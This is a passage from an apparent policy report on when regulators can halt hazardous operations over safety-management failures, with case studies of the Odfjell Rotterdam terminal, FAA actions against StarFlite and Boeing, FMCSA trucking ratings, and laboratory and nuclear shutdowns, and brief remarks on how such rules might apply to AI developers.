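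### Whether a deficient SMS is enough

Article 19 does not limit an operator's "measures" to equipment. The directive requires an SMS in order to prevent major accidents, so the natural reading is that a sufficiently bad SMS can justify closure on its own. Romania's criteria support this reading. An operator meets one of them if its documents lack the minimum information about its SMS, or if that information does not reflect the complexity of the site. This criterion would cover a missing element, but it is less clear that it would cover a procedure that staff ignore, or one that they follow but that does not work.

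Several officials who apply the directive doubt that they could close a site because of deficiencies in its safety management system (SMS). The Belgian respondent thought closure would be very difficult if the deficiencies were only procedural, because there has to be "a real, tangible safety problem, not just a paper problem". A German respondent would not rely on "soft skill deficiencies" such as a lack of competence, which are hard to prove in court. German authorities mostly cite technical deficiencies and bring in outside experts. An Italian respondent said that judges and lawyers have difficulty with anything about how an SMS is implemented.

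Two Hungarian cases in Domján's survey show that courts expect authorities to prove the grounds for a prohibition. At a fertiliser plant, inspectors noticed a smell and found dead birds around a tank that was leaking hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas. They shut down the process safely and prohibited the use of the equipment until the company had corrected the fault. The operator sued and lost. In the other case, the authority tried to close an entire plant on the grounds that the equipment had aged badly and the site lacked the staff and material conditions for safe operation. The court annulled the decision for lack of proof.

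The successful order was also much narrower, and anyone could understand the danger. The distinction between physical evidence and evidence about management does not fully explain the courts' decisions, since ageing equipment is physical too. An authority that wants to act on a deficient SMS therefore has good reason to look for its physical consequences and to start with the part of the site where they are worst. After years of neglected maintenance, it will usually find such consequences, but an authority applying a Seveso-style rule to AI might not.

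### Appeals and the British rules

Britain kept the duty when it left the European Union. Regulation 23 of the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) requires the authority to prohibit operation if the operator's measures are seriously deficient, and allows it to do so if required information is late.

Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, British inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity in almost any workplace if they believe it involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect immediately, and the inspector does not have to identify a breach of the law. An employer's appeal to an employment tribunal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which orders the employer to correct a violation by a certain date, but it suspends a prohibition notice only if the tribunal agrees. The activity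 therefore normally remains stopped during the dispute, as in an American mine under a withdrawal order.

The ordinary notice is probably easier to use for a badly corroded vessel, because the inspector only needs to identify a risky activity. Regulation 23 is most useful when the operator's whole approach to major accidents is failing but no single activity stands out as dangerous, although the evidence is also hardest to present in those cases.

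Elsewhere, courts have sometimes let the operator continue. In 2019 an Italian regional court suspended an authority's decision because the operator, although in financial trouble, showed that it had already begun to do what the authority had asked. Other disputes last so long that the final ruling matters little. The Dutch respondent described two companies that stopped the relevant activities and also went to court, one of which lost after several years.

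### The Odfjell terminal in Rotterdam

The best-documented shutdown took place in July 2012 at the Rotterdam tank terminal of Odfjell, a Norwegian shipping group. The 2012 directive did not yet apply, but its predecessor contained the same duty to prohibit operation. The terminal stored chemicals and petroleum products, and its oldest tanks dated from the 1950s and 1960s. The Dutch Safety Board's *Odfjell Terminals Rotterdam* (2013) examined how Odfjell and its regulators had behaved since the company bought the site in 2000.

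The terminal's management and equipment were both in poor condition. The company had written its SMS to satisfy the law and the inspectors, and its procedures did not adequately identify hazards. Managers were not actively involved in safety, and the terminal relied on its workers' knowledge. Maintenance was behind schedule throughout the twelve years. Between 2005 and 2011, nobody tested the systems for cooling the tanks and putting out fires. In 2012, tests showed that the systems on most tanks did not work. The site had no major fires or incidents with direct victims in those years.

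The regulators had known for years that safety was poor. They recorded 64 violations from 2003 to 2011, according to an annex published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The main regulator, the regional environment agency DCMR, believed a good relationship with the company would work best. It negotiated action plans, which the company carried out partly or not at all, and it seldom imposed sanctions. When the number of recorded violations fell, DCMR took this as a sign of improvement.

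The Safety Board traced part of the problem to the way Dutch authorities inspected hazardous sites. Inspectors started from the company's management system and randomly checked whether the documents matched the plant. The board thought this unsuitable for a company whose installations were not in order, because the paperwork could improve while the site remained just as dangerous. Lloyd's, meanwhile, kept renewing the terminal's environmental management certificate despite the shortcomings it found during audits. Shell, the largest customer, trusted the government to supervise the site, and the parent company trusted both the certificate and the government.

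Then, in the summer of 2011, about 219 tonnes of butane, a highly flammable gas, escaped over two weeks. The company did not report the leak to DCMR, but a whistleblower made it public. The authorities now began to test equipment, arrive unannounced and impose sanctions. They did not begin with the whole site:

- On 6 March 2012, labour inspectors stopped work at several places. They lifted the stop on one jetty the next day, after the company had dealt with the danger of falling, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2012).
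- In April, DCMR barred the company from blending butane until it had investigated the leak and taken measures to prevent another. The ban was still in force the following January, as a second letter to the Tweede Kamer (2013) reported.
- After the March inspection, DCMR also ordered the company to prove that all its storage tanks were sound, 80 of them before 1 August, according to Tweede Kamer records.
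- On 20 July, it ordered the company to empty five tanks within 48 hours and another 15 within a week.

Emptying the tanks safely took longer than DCMR had assumed, so it extended the deadline for the last ones. A fire crew stood by on the site from 20 July at Odfjell's expense (Holtackers, Omtzigt and Atsma, 2012, in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, the record of parliamentary questions). Shutting down a hazardous site carries its own risks, and too short a deadline can add to them.

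On 27 July Odfjell announced that it would shut down its Rotterdam terminal within 24 hours. All movements by truck, train, barge and ship would stop until the company had checked the fire-fighting equipment of the tanks concerned, except for deliveries to factories that might otherwise have had to shut down, according to Reuters' *Safety Shutdown and Recovery Plan at Odfjell Terminals, Rotterdam* (2012).

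The Safety Board, which investigated the case, found that the authorities had threatened a total shutdown and increased the pressure until the company itself decided to close the terminal. newsinenglish.no's *Shipowner forced to close Rotterdam terminal* reported instead that the authorities had ordered the closure, but the board's version is more credible and fits the legal position at the time. In Leegte and Atsma's exchange in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2012), the responsible state secretary explained that the province could in principle close a site, but only if closure was proportionate, and that courts had regularly ruled against total closures on this ground. By acting on strong evidence against particular tanks, the authorities made it very hard for the company to carry on and avoided having to defend a closure of the whole terminal in court.

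### Reopening the terminal, and the cost

Before using each tank again, Odfjell had to show that it met the legal requirements. Inspectors had approved 75 tanks by early February 2013, according to DCMR's *Odfjell onverminderd onder verscherpt toezicht* (2013). Maritime Professional's *Odfjell Reports Weak Q4 2012 Chemical Tankship Market* (2013) reported that the approved tanks held 717,000 cubic metres at the end of January and that the company expected to have 1.2 million available by mid-year.

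In October 2012, while the terminal was reopening under intense supervision, inspectors also graded parts of its management on whether they were documented, suitable and carried out by staff. The company was behind with its pipe inspections and had no written procedure for responding to an overfill alarm, although the operators knew what to do. DCMR took enforcement action to have the violations corrected but judged that none of them made the work at the main terminal unsafe. At Odfjell's separate maritime terminal, the inspectors found a water cannon that was not connected to the fire main and other faults in the fire-fighting equipment. The company immediately stopped transferring cargo between ships there because of these faults.

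The shutdown had no clear end date because the tanks returned to service one at a time, and some were still out of service in February 2014. By then the company had applied for a new environmental licence and had to suspend reopening old tanks. *Disappointing Fourth Quarter* (2014) recorded a net write-down of $76 million on the terminal because Odfjell expected less capacity and business there in the coming years.

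A court had fined the company €3 million in December 2013 for a series of environmental offences. In April 2014 the company announced that it would cut 112 of the terminal's 265 jobs, according to DutchNews' *Odfjell scraps half its jobs* (2014). Odfjell sold the terminal in 2018 and reported $16 million in related losses in *Chemical tanker market remained unchanged from previous quarter*.

Some of these losses might have come anyway, since the company would have had to repair or replace its old tanks at some point. But the write-down alone was nearly twenty times the fine. The Safety Board thought preventive maintenance would have paid off for Odfjell. The company had treated safety as a cost, which was reasonable only as long as nobody was likely to stop it.

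It is less clear whether the Odfjell shutdown made other sites safer. *Dangerous chemical companies still not up to scratch on safety* (DutchNews, 2017) reports that the Safety Board found worthwhile improvements in safety management at high-risk Dutch companies, but was not yet convinced that the sector's overall level of safety was appropriate and sustainable. The authorities had also changed their methods after 2012, so the improvements may owe as much to stricter inspection as to Odfjell's example.

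### How often authorities prohibit operation

Authorities prohibited the operation of 67 sites between 2019 and 2022 because of seriously deficient safety measures, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). That is about 17 a year, and 0.6 per cent of the 11,059 sites under the directive over the four years. Nine of the 27 member states reported all of the prohibitions. The Commission's database recorded a similar number of major accidents, 62, in the same period.

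The Commission does not give the reasons for each prohibition, so it is impossible to say how many were based on a deficient SMS. Some probably followed accidents. In Domján's survey, the German authorities said they mostly propose a prohibition after an incident and keep the installation closed until the operator has taken technical measures to prevent another. This almost always works without a court case. An accident makes the danger easy to prove, but an authority that waits for one loses much of the benefit of being able to act early.

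Comparisons between countries are unreliable. For 2015 to 2018, most member states reported no prohibitions. The European Commission counted 8,207 coercive measures of all kinds, 93 per cent of them reported by the Netherlands and Romania. These two countries cannot have had close to that share of Europe's badly run sites, so national authorities must differ greatly in how often they use formal measures, what they count as one, or both.

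The figures also leave out companies that stop before a prohibition takes effect. Dutch authorities first announce a prohibition to the company, and the survey describes three companies that responded by stopping the activities themselves. A shutdown like Odfjell's would not appear in the count either. The 67 prohibitions are therefore a minimum for the number of sites that stopped because an authority was ready to close them.

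## Losing the right to operate in aviation and trucking

An airline needs a certificate from its regulator to carry passengers, and the regulator can stop the airline by suspending or revoking that certificate. This power is broad enough to cover bad management, but cases in which the FAA used it for that reason alone are hard to find. US trucking rules go further by turning evidence of weak safety management into a score, and a company that scores badly enough must stop operating by a fixed date.

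### How a certificate changes the burden

An airline in the United States may not fly until it shows the FAA that it has suitable aircraft, crews, manuals and managers, and it must stay qualified for as long as it operates. A chemical plant, by contrast, can run without OSHA's permission, and OSHA has to prove a violation for a fine to stand.

The FAA can sometimes take away the right to operate without finding a violation. *49 USC 44709*, reproduced by OpenJurist, allows it to amend, modify, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate if it decides, after an investigation, that safety and the public interest require it. In principle, an airline could therefore lose its certificate because its management had become unsafe, even if inspectors had not found an unsafe aircraft or an unqualified pilot.

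If the airline appeals, the FAA still has to prove its case. The airline carries the burden of proof mainly when it wants to fly again after an indefinite suspension, because it must then show that it meets the standards.

### Suspension, revocation and amendment

The FAA suspends a certificate for a fixed number of days to punish the holder and deter others, and the suspension ends whether or not anything has improved. An indefinite suspension lasts until the holder shows that it meets the standards for its certificate. The FAA revokes a certificate when it concludes that the holder is no longer qualified to hold it.

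Suppose a regional airline trains its pilots properly on one type of aircraft but has let the training lapse on another. The FAA could suspend the whole certificate for ten days, which would punish the airline but leave the pilots untrained. It could suspend the certificate indefinitely, until the airline had trained them. Or it could amend the certificate to remove the second type of aircraft and let the airline keep flying the first. The amendment fits the problem best. It resembles a European authority's power to close one unit of a chemical plant and leave the rest running.

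Suspending an airline for a fixed period also strands its passengers, so a fine often takes the place of a suspension. According to the FAA, some cases that begin as suspensions or revocations end with a civil penalty, and the board that hears appeals can also substitute one. Before adjustment for inflation, the penalty for each violation generally ranges from $1,100 to $75,000, and the FAA can itself impose up to $1.2 million on a larger company. To collect more, it must settle or refer the case to the Department of Justice, which can sue.

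### Appeals and emergency orders

Before acting on a certificate, the FAA must give the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, a chance to answer them. Many cases settle at this stage, often after an informal conference with an FAA lawyer. If the FAA still issues an order, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency. An administrative law judge hears the case first. It can then go to the full board, if either side asks, and after that to a federal court of appeals. The appeal normally suspends the order, so the airline can keep flying in the meantime.

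If the FAA tells the board that there is an emergency and safety requires an order to take effect immediately, the holder must stop operating at once and can appeal afterwards. The holder has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. If the board finds no emergency, the holder can resume operating during the appeal. Otherwise the order stays in effect until the board decides the whole case, which the statute requires it to do within 60 days of the appeal.

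These deadlines are short compared with a contested OSHA case, but still long for a small airline. An operator that petitions on the last possible day could be grounded for a week even if it successfully challenges the emergency finding, and for more than two months if it loses that challenge but wins the appeal. While grounded, it would earn nothing from flying but still be paying for its aircraft and staff. For many small operators, the five-day ruling on the emergency probably matters more than the final ruling.

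The FAA's own policy limits the use of this power. The FAA (2018) issued its enforcement handbook, Order 2150.3C, and has since amended it 13 times. The handbook covers actions from informal correction to the seizure of aircraft. The FAA (2022) revision prohibits staff from using emergency action as a punishment or combining it with one. An emergency order must therefore be based on the danger of letting the company continue to operate, however badly it behaved in the past.

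### Why most SMS findings end in an agreed correction

Part 5 of the FAA's regulations sets out its requirements for safety management systems. An inspector might find that pilots at a regional airline use its hazard reporting system, but that nobody has analysed their reports for a year. The airline would be in violation because Part 5 requires the analysis, but it would probably not be in danger of losing its certificate yet.

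The handbook gives the inspector three levels of response. The mildest is a compliance action, in which the airline and the FAA agree on a remedy, such as hiring an analyst and working through the backlog. The next is administrative action, which can be a warning notice or a letter of correction, according to ARSA's *FAA Enforcement Process*, a guide from the trade association for aircraft repair stations. In a warning notice, the FAA sets out the facts and says they may amount to a violation. In a letter of correction, it records what the company has done or agreed to do. If the company does not complete the agreed correction, the FAA can move to the third level, legal enforcement, through a civil penalty or certificate action.

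An airline that made an honest mistake and is willing and able to correct it can usually expect to stay on the first level. Intentional or reckless conduct leads to legal enforcement. An FAA official described the agency's job as fixing the problem rather than punishing. Order 2150.3C added this approach to the guidance on sanctions, which had sometimes conflicted with it, according to the National Law Review.

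The policy also protects the FAA's supply of information, much of which comes from airlines' voluntary disclosures, recorded flight data and crew reports. Punishing a company for problems found in its own audit gives every other company a reason to audit less thoroughly.

Certificate actions that rest on Part 5 alone are hard to find. In the revocations the FAA has announced, the management failure usually comes with a more concrete violation. The FAA does not publicise most of its agreed corrections, however, so some airlines may have reformed their management for fear of losing the certificate without the public knowing.

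The FAA (2020) revoked the certificate of Paradigm Air Operators, a company in Dallas, by emergency order. It alleged that Paradigm lacked the managers and safety staff an air carrier must have, and that it had operated dozens of unauthorised charter flights with unqualified pilots.

### StarFlite

On 27 February 2026 the FAA (2026) revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a charter operator in Houston, with immediate effect. It alleged that between November 2019 and November 2024 the company's managers knowingly made false entries in the training records of at least ten pilots, including the chief pilot. The entries recorded flight tests and competency checks that had never taken place. The FAA said that StarFlite used unqualified pilots on at least 170 flights as a result.

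The FAA also found that StarFlite lacked qualified managers to ensure safe operations and that its conduct showed a disregard for public safety. Halldale's *FAA Revokes Operator Certificate After Systematic Falsification of Pilot Training Records* (2026) describes emergency revocations as relatively rare and says the FAA skipped milder steps and issued this one because of the disregard it found.

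This finding was partly about management. The managers themselves falsified the records, and their lack of qualifications was a reason to stop the company regardless of any particular flight. But the FAA did not have to rely on that reason. Anyone can understand why a pilot who has not passed a test should not carry passengers, and the 170 flights made the danger easy to prove. The FAA could not have based the case on a missing SMS, because it had given charter operators until May 2027 to set one up. The rules on qualified managers are separate and much older.

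An inspector who checked only StarFlite's files would have found a complete set of training records. To discover that the tests had not happened, someone had to compare the files with other evidence, such as flight logs or the pilots' own accounts. An emergency procedure can remove a dangerous operator within hours, but only once the regulator knows about the danger. At StarFlite, the falsification lasted five years by the FAA's account, and the emergency order came 15 months after the last false entry. The FAA has not said when it learned of the false entries.

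### Pakistan International Airlines

An unresolved SMS finding contributed to the much larger suspension of Pakistan International Airlines (PIA). Airlines from outside the European Union need an authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to fly there. EASA suspended PIA's authorisation from 1 July 2020, initially for six months.

The immediate cause was a scandal over pilots' licences. A PIA aircraft had crashed in Karachi on 22 May, killing 97 of the 99 people on board. A month later Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that about 260 of the country's 860 active pilots had dubious licences, because other people had sat their exams. EASA doubted that the licences were valid and that Pakistan's regulator could oversee its airlines properly. It also had an open finding from its earlier assessment of PIA, because the airline had not shown that its SMS was working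 as it should.

EASA had known about the problem with PIA's SMS before the crash and had let PIA keep operating while the airline worked on a correction. The finding alone did not stop PIA from operating. It probably mattered because an airline with a sound SMS might have been able to show that it could detect and manage the risk from doubtful licences, and PIA could not show this convincingly.

PIA's suspension, initially set at six months, lasted almost four and a half years. EASA lifted it on 29 November 2024, after regaining confidence in the Pakistani regulator, and PIA resumed flights to Paris in January 2025. Britain, which has made its own decisions since leaving the EU, lifted its restrictions in July 2025. PIA could not reform the authority that licensed its pilots, even if it repaired its own SMS. A company suspended partly because of failures elsewhere may therefore be unable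 to meet the restart conditions on its own.

### The limit on Boeing's production

The FAA took a different approach to Boeing, which it could hardly shut down. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that model the next day. On 24 January, it approved an inspection procedure that would let them return to service. The FAA (2024) also told Boeing that it would not agree to any increase in MAX production or any new production line until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality control problems.

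The FAA limited Boeing to 38 aircraft a month, according to AviationPros. Boeing was already trying to stabilise output at that rate and had signalled to suppliers that it would speed up later in the quarter, Air Freight News reported. The FAA also halted work on a planned assembly line in Everett, Washington, north of Boeing's main 737 factory in Renton. These measures capped Boeing's growth but allowed it to go on building and selling as many aircraft as before.

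Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call the FAA's monthly cap on MAX production unprecedented. Its legal form is also unusual, because the FAA's announcement does not cite Section 44709 or any other power to set such a limit. The FAA could block a new production line by withholding the approval a manufacturer needs to build aircraft on it, but the legal basis for the monthly number is less clear. Boeing had little reason to challenge the limit in court, because each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly, and the FAA was issuing the MAX certificates itself instead of leaving the task to Boeing.

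#### From quality control to safety management

The FAA's first grounds for acting concerned the product. A six-week audit of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems then found failures in how the companies controlled manufacturing processes, handled and stored parts, and controlled finished products. In February 2024 the agency extended its demands to management, giving Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to correct the audit findings, develop its SMS further and link it to its quality management system, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Boeing had committed itself to the SMS in 2019. The plan had to strengthen its system for employees to report safety concerns, simplify work instructions, increase internal audits and state how Boeing would measure whether these changes worked.

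A panel of 24 experts began examining Boeing's safety management in early 2023, under a law that Congress passed after the two MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. It had been at work for most of a year when the door plug came off. In February 2024, after interviewing more than 250 people, it reported that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. The regulator imposed the cap only after the near-disaster, and made fixing the weaknesses in Boeing's SMS a condition for lifting it.

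Once the plan was in place, senior FAA officials met Boeing every week to go through its performance figures, with a broader review each month. The agency has loosened its control in stages:

| Date | FAA limit (737 MAX a month) | Position at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | Already aiming to stabilise at 38 |
| October 2025 | 42 | Increase allowed after FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines |
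| May 2026 | 47 | Increase allowed after a final review; Boeing had first tested its system at that rate |
| November 2026 | 47 | Not expected to reach 47 until early 2027 |

The FAA also began to return some certification work to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, it let the company issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025).

Boeing (2026) told investors that the Everett line started production at a low rate in July 2026. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 23 November that the FAA had added the 737 to the production certificate for Everett. Boeing still had to pass the last stages of an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line and raise its output.

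#### Whether the cap made a difference

For much of the time, Boeing could not build as many aircraft as the FAA allowed. Output in 2024 was well below 38 a month, according to Fortune (2025), and a strike stopped production that autumn. In 2026 Boeing could not make wings fast enough. When it announced in October that it would miss its target of 47 a month for the year, its shares fell 9.5 per cent in early trading, as KSL's *Boeing share price plummets with slower 737 production* reported. The cap probably had its greatest direct effect in 2025, after output had recovered to 38 a month and before the FAA allowed 42.

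The cap's indirect effect may have been larger. Observers had blamed Boeing's defects on habitually raising production faster than its factories could manage, and a cap removes the reward for doing that. It also makes growth conditional on quality, and Boeing, with more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order, badly wants to grow. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had improved by 40 per cent since the start of 2025, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. That is the company's own figure, and the change of leadership in 2024 may explain as much of the improvement as the cap does.

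Boeing now says it uses its SMS to decide when it is ready for a higher production rate. An SMS is meant to guide such decisions, but the FAA then has to check their quality as well as the aircraft. Its administrator's public support for Boeing will also make it harder for the agency to refuse an increase. Bryan Bedford said in May 2026 that "It's important for the country that Boeing is successful", according to the Miami Herald, and predicted further increases within months.

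StarFlite lost its certificate at once, whereas Boeing kept building aircraft, partly because closing Boeing's lines would have harmed many more outsiders. The FAA could ground a small charter company with little effect on anyone but its staff and customers, but a halt to all 737 production would have hurt hundreds of suppliers and airlines that had done nothing wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite's television regulator had only one sanction, which was too drastic to use. The FAA avoided that problem by using an intermediate sanction, a cap on growth. Such a cap could suit other companies that a government is reluctant to close, including AI developers, whose growth depends on computing power. It is much less suitable when the existing operation is too dangerous to continue.

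### How the trucking rating works

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate truck and bus companies, judges far more operators than the FAA does, most of them small, so its method is more mechanical. Part 385 of its regulations requires a company to have adequate safety management controls, and investigators infer the quality of those controls from how often the company breaks particular rules.

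The method distinguishes "acute" rules from "critical" ones. Violating an acute rule, for example by knowingly using a driver who has tested positive for drugs, is so serious that the company must correct it immediately, and a single violation counts. Critical rules concern management or operational controls, and violations count only if the investigator finds a pattern, meaning more than one violation and violations in at least 10 per cent of the records examined. One driver who exceeds the legal hours may have made a personal mistake, but if drivers exceed them in an eighth of the records, the company is probably not supervising them.

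The investigator groups the results into up to six factors: general matters, drivers, operations, vehicles, hazardous materials and accidents. In most of them, an acute violation or a critical pattern scores one point, but a critical pattern under the rules on driving hours scores two. One point makes a factor "conditional" and two make it "unsatisfactory". The company is rated unsatisfactory if two factors are unsatisfactory, or if one is unsatisfactory and at least three others are conditional.

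For example, a freight company with 20 drivers can fail without having had an accident. An investigator checks 120 daily records and finds that in 15 of them (12.5 per cent) the driver drove for longer than the law allows. That pattern scores two points, which makes the operations factor unsatisfactory. Qualification files are missing for three of the 20 drivers, and four drivers began driving before the company had received their drug test results. Each of these patterns scores one point, so the driver factor is also unsatisfactory. The company fails because two factors are unsatisfactory.

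If the three missing files had been in order, the driver factor would have been only conditional, and the company could have kept operating with a conditional rating. A clear threshold is easy to apply and defend, but a small difference in the records can decide whether a company survives. The threshold also measures management only through its results, so a carelessly managed company whose records happened to be in order would pass.

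### The deadlines for improvement

The 46-day and 61-day limits give a company time to respond before it has to stop operating. If the freight company receives its notice on 1 March, it must stop on 1 May. A bus company or a carrier of placarded hazardous materials must stop on 16 April.

The company has two ways to avoid this. It can argue that the agency made a mistake, or show that it has corrected the problems and ask for a better rating. Under the rule, a company claiming a mistake should apply within 15 days. The FMCSA then has 45 days to decide in a freight case and 30 days in a bus or hazardous materials case, so a company that applies on time should have its answer just before the deadline. The same decision periods apply to a request based on corrective action. If a freight company is making a good-faith effort to improve, the FMCSA can also let it operate for up to 60 more days,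 until the end of June in this example. Companies that carry passengers or placarded hazardous materials cannot get this extension.

Delay therefore hurts a trucking company, as it does a mine under a withdrawal order. If the company does nothing, it has to close, and the agency does not have to catch it again or persuade a judge. However, the FMCSA decides both kinds of request itself, so the company gets an independent hearing only if it goes to court. The agency can also order a company to stop operating immediately if it poses an imminent hazard.

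The automatic deadline applies only to companies that investigators reach. When the FMCSA proposed a new rating method in 2016, it said that it could investigate about 15,000 companies a year and that fewer than half of those received a rating. It was then responsible for roughly 500,000 companies, so it could investigate each one every 33 years on average, although it concentrates on those with poor records. In the year analysed for the proposal, it had proposed 1,232 unsatisfactory ratings, or about one for every 400 companies. Many companies that receive such a notice improve before the deadline, so fewer had to stop operating.

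The 2016 proposal would have used data from roadside inspections to assess about 75,000 companies a month, and the FMCSA expected to find 3,056 companies unfit in a year under it. Trucking companies objected that the data were unreliable, and the agency withdrew the proposal in March 2017. In August 2023, it asked for comments on how it should determine whether a company is fit to operate.

### Companies that reopen under a new name

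A trucking company consists largely of vehicles, drivers and a registration. Its owner can move the vehicles and drivers to a newly registered company, which regulators call a chameleon carrier. The new company has no violations on its record, so it escapes both the old company's safety rating and any order to stop operating.

In June 2008 the FMCSA ordered Angel Tours, a bus company in Houston, to stop operating after rating it unsatisfactory. On 8 August a bus crashed off a bridge in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. The operator was Iguala BusMex, a new company with the same owner and no federal authority to carry passengers. The FMCSA had identified a dangerous operator, but its order did not keep the owner from running buses through another company.

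In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to measure the problem by searching registration data for new applicants whose details matched those of an older company with a reason to hide its past. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of these, 18 per cent were later involved in a crash that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants. A match does not prove evasion, because a family may have good reasons to start a second company at the same address. But the threefold difference in crash rates suggests that many of the matches were attempts at evasion. At the time, the FMCSA was checking all new bus companies and household movers for such links. These companies made up only about 2 per cent of applicants.

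Since 2012 the FMCSA has had a procedure for ordering a reincarnated company to stop operating and for merging its record with its predecessor's. The agency first has to notice the connection, then show that the owners set up the new company to avoid an order or hide a bad record. This kind of evasion is harder for airlines because the FAA examines their managers, manuals and aircraft before it issues a certificate. A trucking company can start operating after a much lighter check, and a full safety audit normally follows within its first year or so.

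## Stopping laboratories and nuclear plants, and what it takes to restart

To reopen a nuclear plant, its owner has to satisfy the regulator that shut it down. It cannot register a new company and carry on, as some bus operators have done. Universities that depend on federal research money are in much the same position, as are laboratories that must register to keep dangerous pathogens. In the four cases below, authorities stopped work because of how an organisation was managed. The shortest stop by far was the only one that followed a death.

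### Johns Hopkins University, 2001

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore and died in June 2001 after inhaling the drug hexamethonium. Federal rules require an institutional review board, a committee with at least one member from outside science, to approve such a study before it starts. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rules, sent nine people to the university for three days in July. They read the files of more than 60 studies and listened to recordings of two board meetings.

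The boards did not discuss most new studies at a full meeting, according to OHRP's *Human Subjects Protections Under Multiple Project Assurance (MPA) M-1011* (2001), the 19 July letter suspending the research. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. In Roche's case, the investigators and the board both missed published evidence that hexamethonium can damage the lungs, although a routine database search would have found it. OHRP could have stopped only that study, but the poor reviews meant that other studies might have similar faults.

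Under 45 CFR 46.103, an institution must give the government a written assurance that it will protect the people it studies before it can do federally funded research on them. OHRP used the same regulation to suspend Johns Hopkins's assurance immediately, which stopped 2,400 studies with 15,000 participants, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. BioCentury's *HHS sanctions Johns Hopkins* (2001) reported that the suspension did not stop trials funded by companies or other private sponsors, so whether a study had to stop depended on who funded it, regardless of how dangerous it was.

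### Fort Detrick, 2019

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, works with pathogens that the government lists as "select agents" because they could seriously threaten public health. A laboratory that holds them must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture. Army Times (2019) reported that the programme suspended the institute's registration on 18 July 2019 until it corrected its deficiencies.

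The problems began in May 2018, when the base's steam sterilisation plant failed and the institute had to treat its laboratory wastewater with chemicals instead. According to press reports that Senator Van Hollen's office quoted in a letter to the Army, inspectors found that the wastewater system did not meet the programme's standards, and also that staff were not following local procedures and workers in the containment laboratories lacked periodic retraining. The U.S. Army said nobody had detected infectious agents outside the containment areas.

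In its letter *Suspension of Registration* (2021), the Federal Select Agent Program ordered another organisation to stop all work with select agents immediately and store the agents securely. The organisation had 30 days to appeal, but the work had to remain stopped during the appeal (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022). Diagnostic work could continue if it met certain conditions.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

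On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received information that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down one reactor within 36 hours and keep the other, already shut for refuelling, out of operation. Staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, mostly on the night shift, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Managers at every level of the plant had known and condoned this, or should have known.

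The NRC needed only to conclude that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. It did not have to show that an accident was likely. The order took effect as soon as it was issued, as the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted, and the company had to justify a restart.

Milder measures had already failed. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator apparently asleep, and a year later the agency criticised the staff's complacency and management's lack of involvement. Between 1970 and 1987 the company paid $485,000 in penalties for eight notices of violation, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989).

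### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2021

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority issued its order of 14 April 2021 against the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. The plant, the largest in the world by capacity, had been offline since 2012, according to DW's *Japan allows world's biggest nuclear plant to restart* (2023). Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was preparing to restart one of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactors.

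In September 2020 an employee entered the central control room of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant with a colleague's identity card. In January 2021 it emerged that some of the plant's security equipment had not been working for about 11 months and that TEPCO had no effective substitute. In a plain-language account, 原子力規制庁's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の核物質防護に係る追加検査及び東京電力に対する原子炉設置者としての適格性判断の再確認* (2024), the authority's staff blamed the card incident partly on a belief that there were no bad people at TEPCO.

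The authority put the plant in the fourth of five inspection categories. Only the fifth means that the authority cannot allow a plant to operate, according to TEPCO's *Result of Nuclear Regulatory Inspections (Additional Inspections pertaining to the Physical Protection)* (2023). But the authority also used its powers under Japan's reactor law to bar TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel on the site until the company's improvements had clearly worked, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY 2020 Annual Report*. TEPCO could not load a reactor without moving fuel, so the order had almost the same effect as a ban on operation.

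### The four cases compared

| | Johns Hopkins | Fort Detrick | Peach Bottom | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Boards did not properly review most studies | Staff ignored procedures and lacked retraining; wastewater treatment below standard | Operators slept on duty; managers condoned it or failed to notice | Misuse of an identity card; security equipment out of order for about 11 months |
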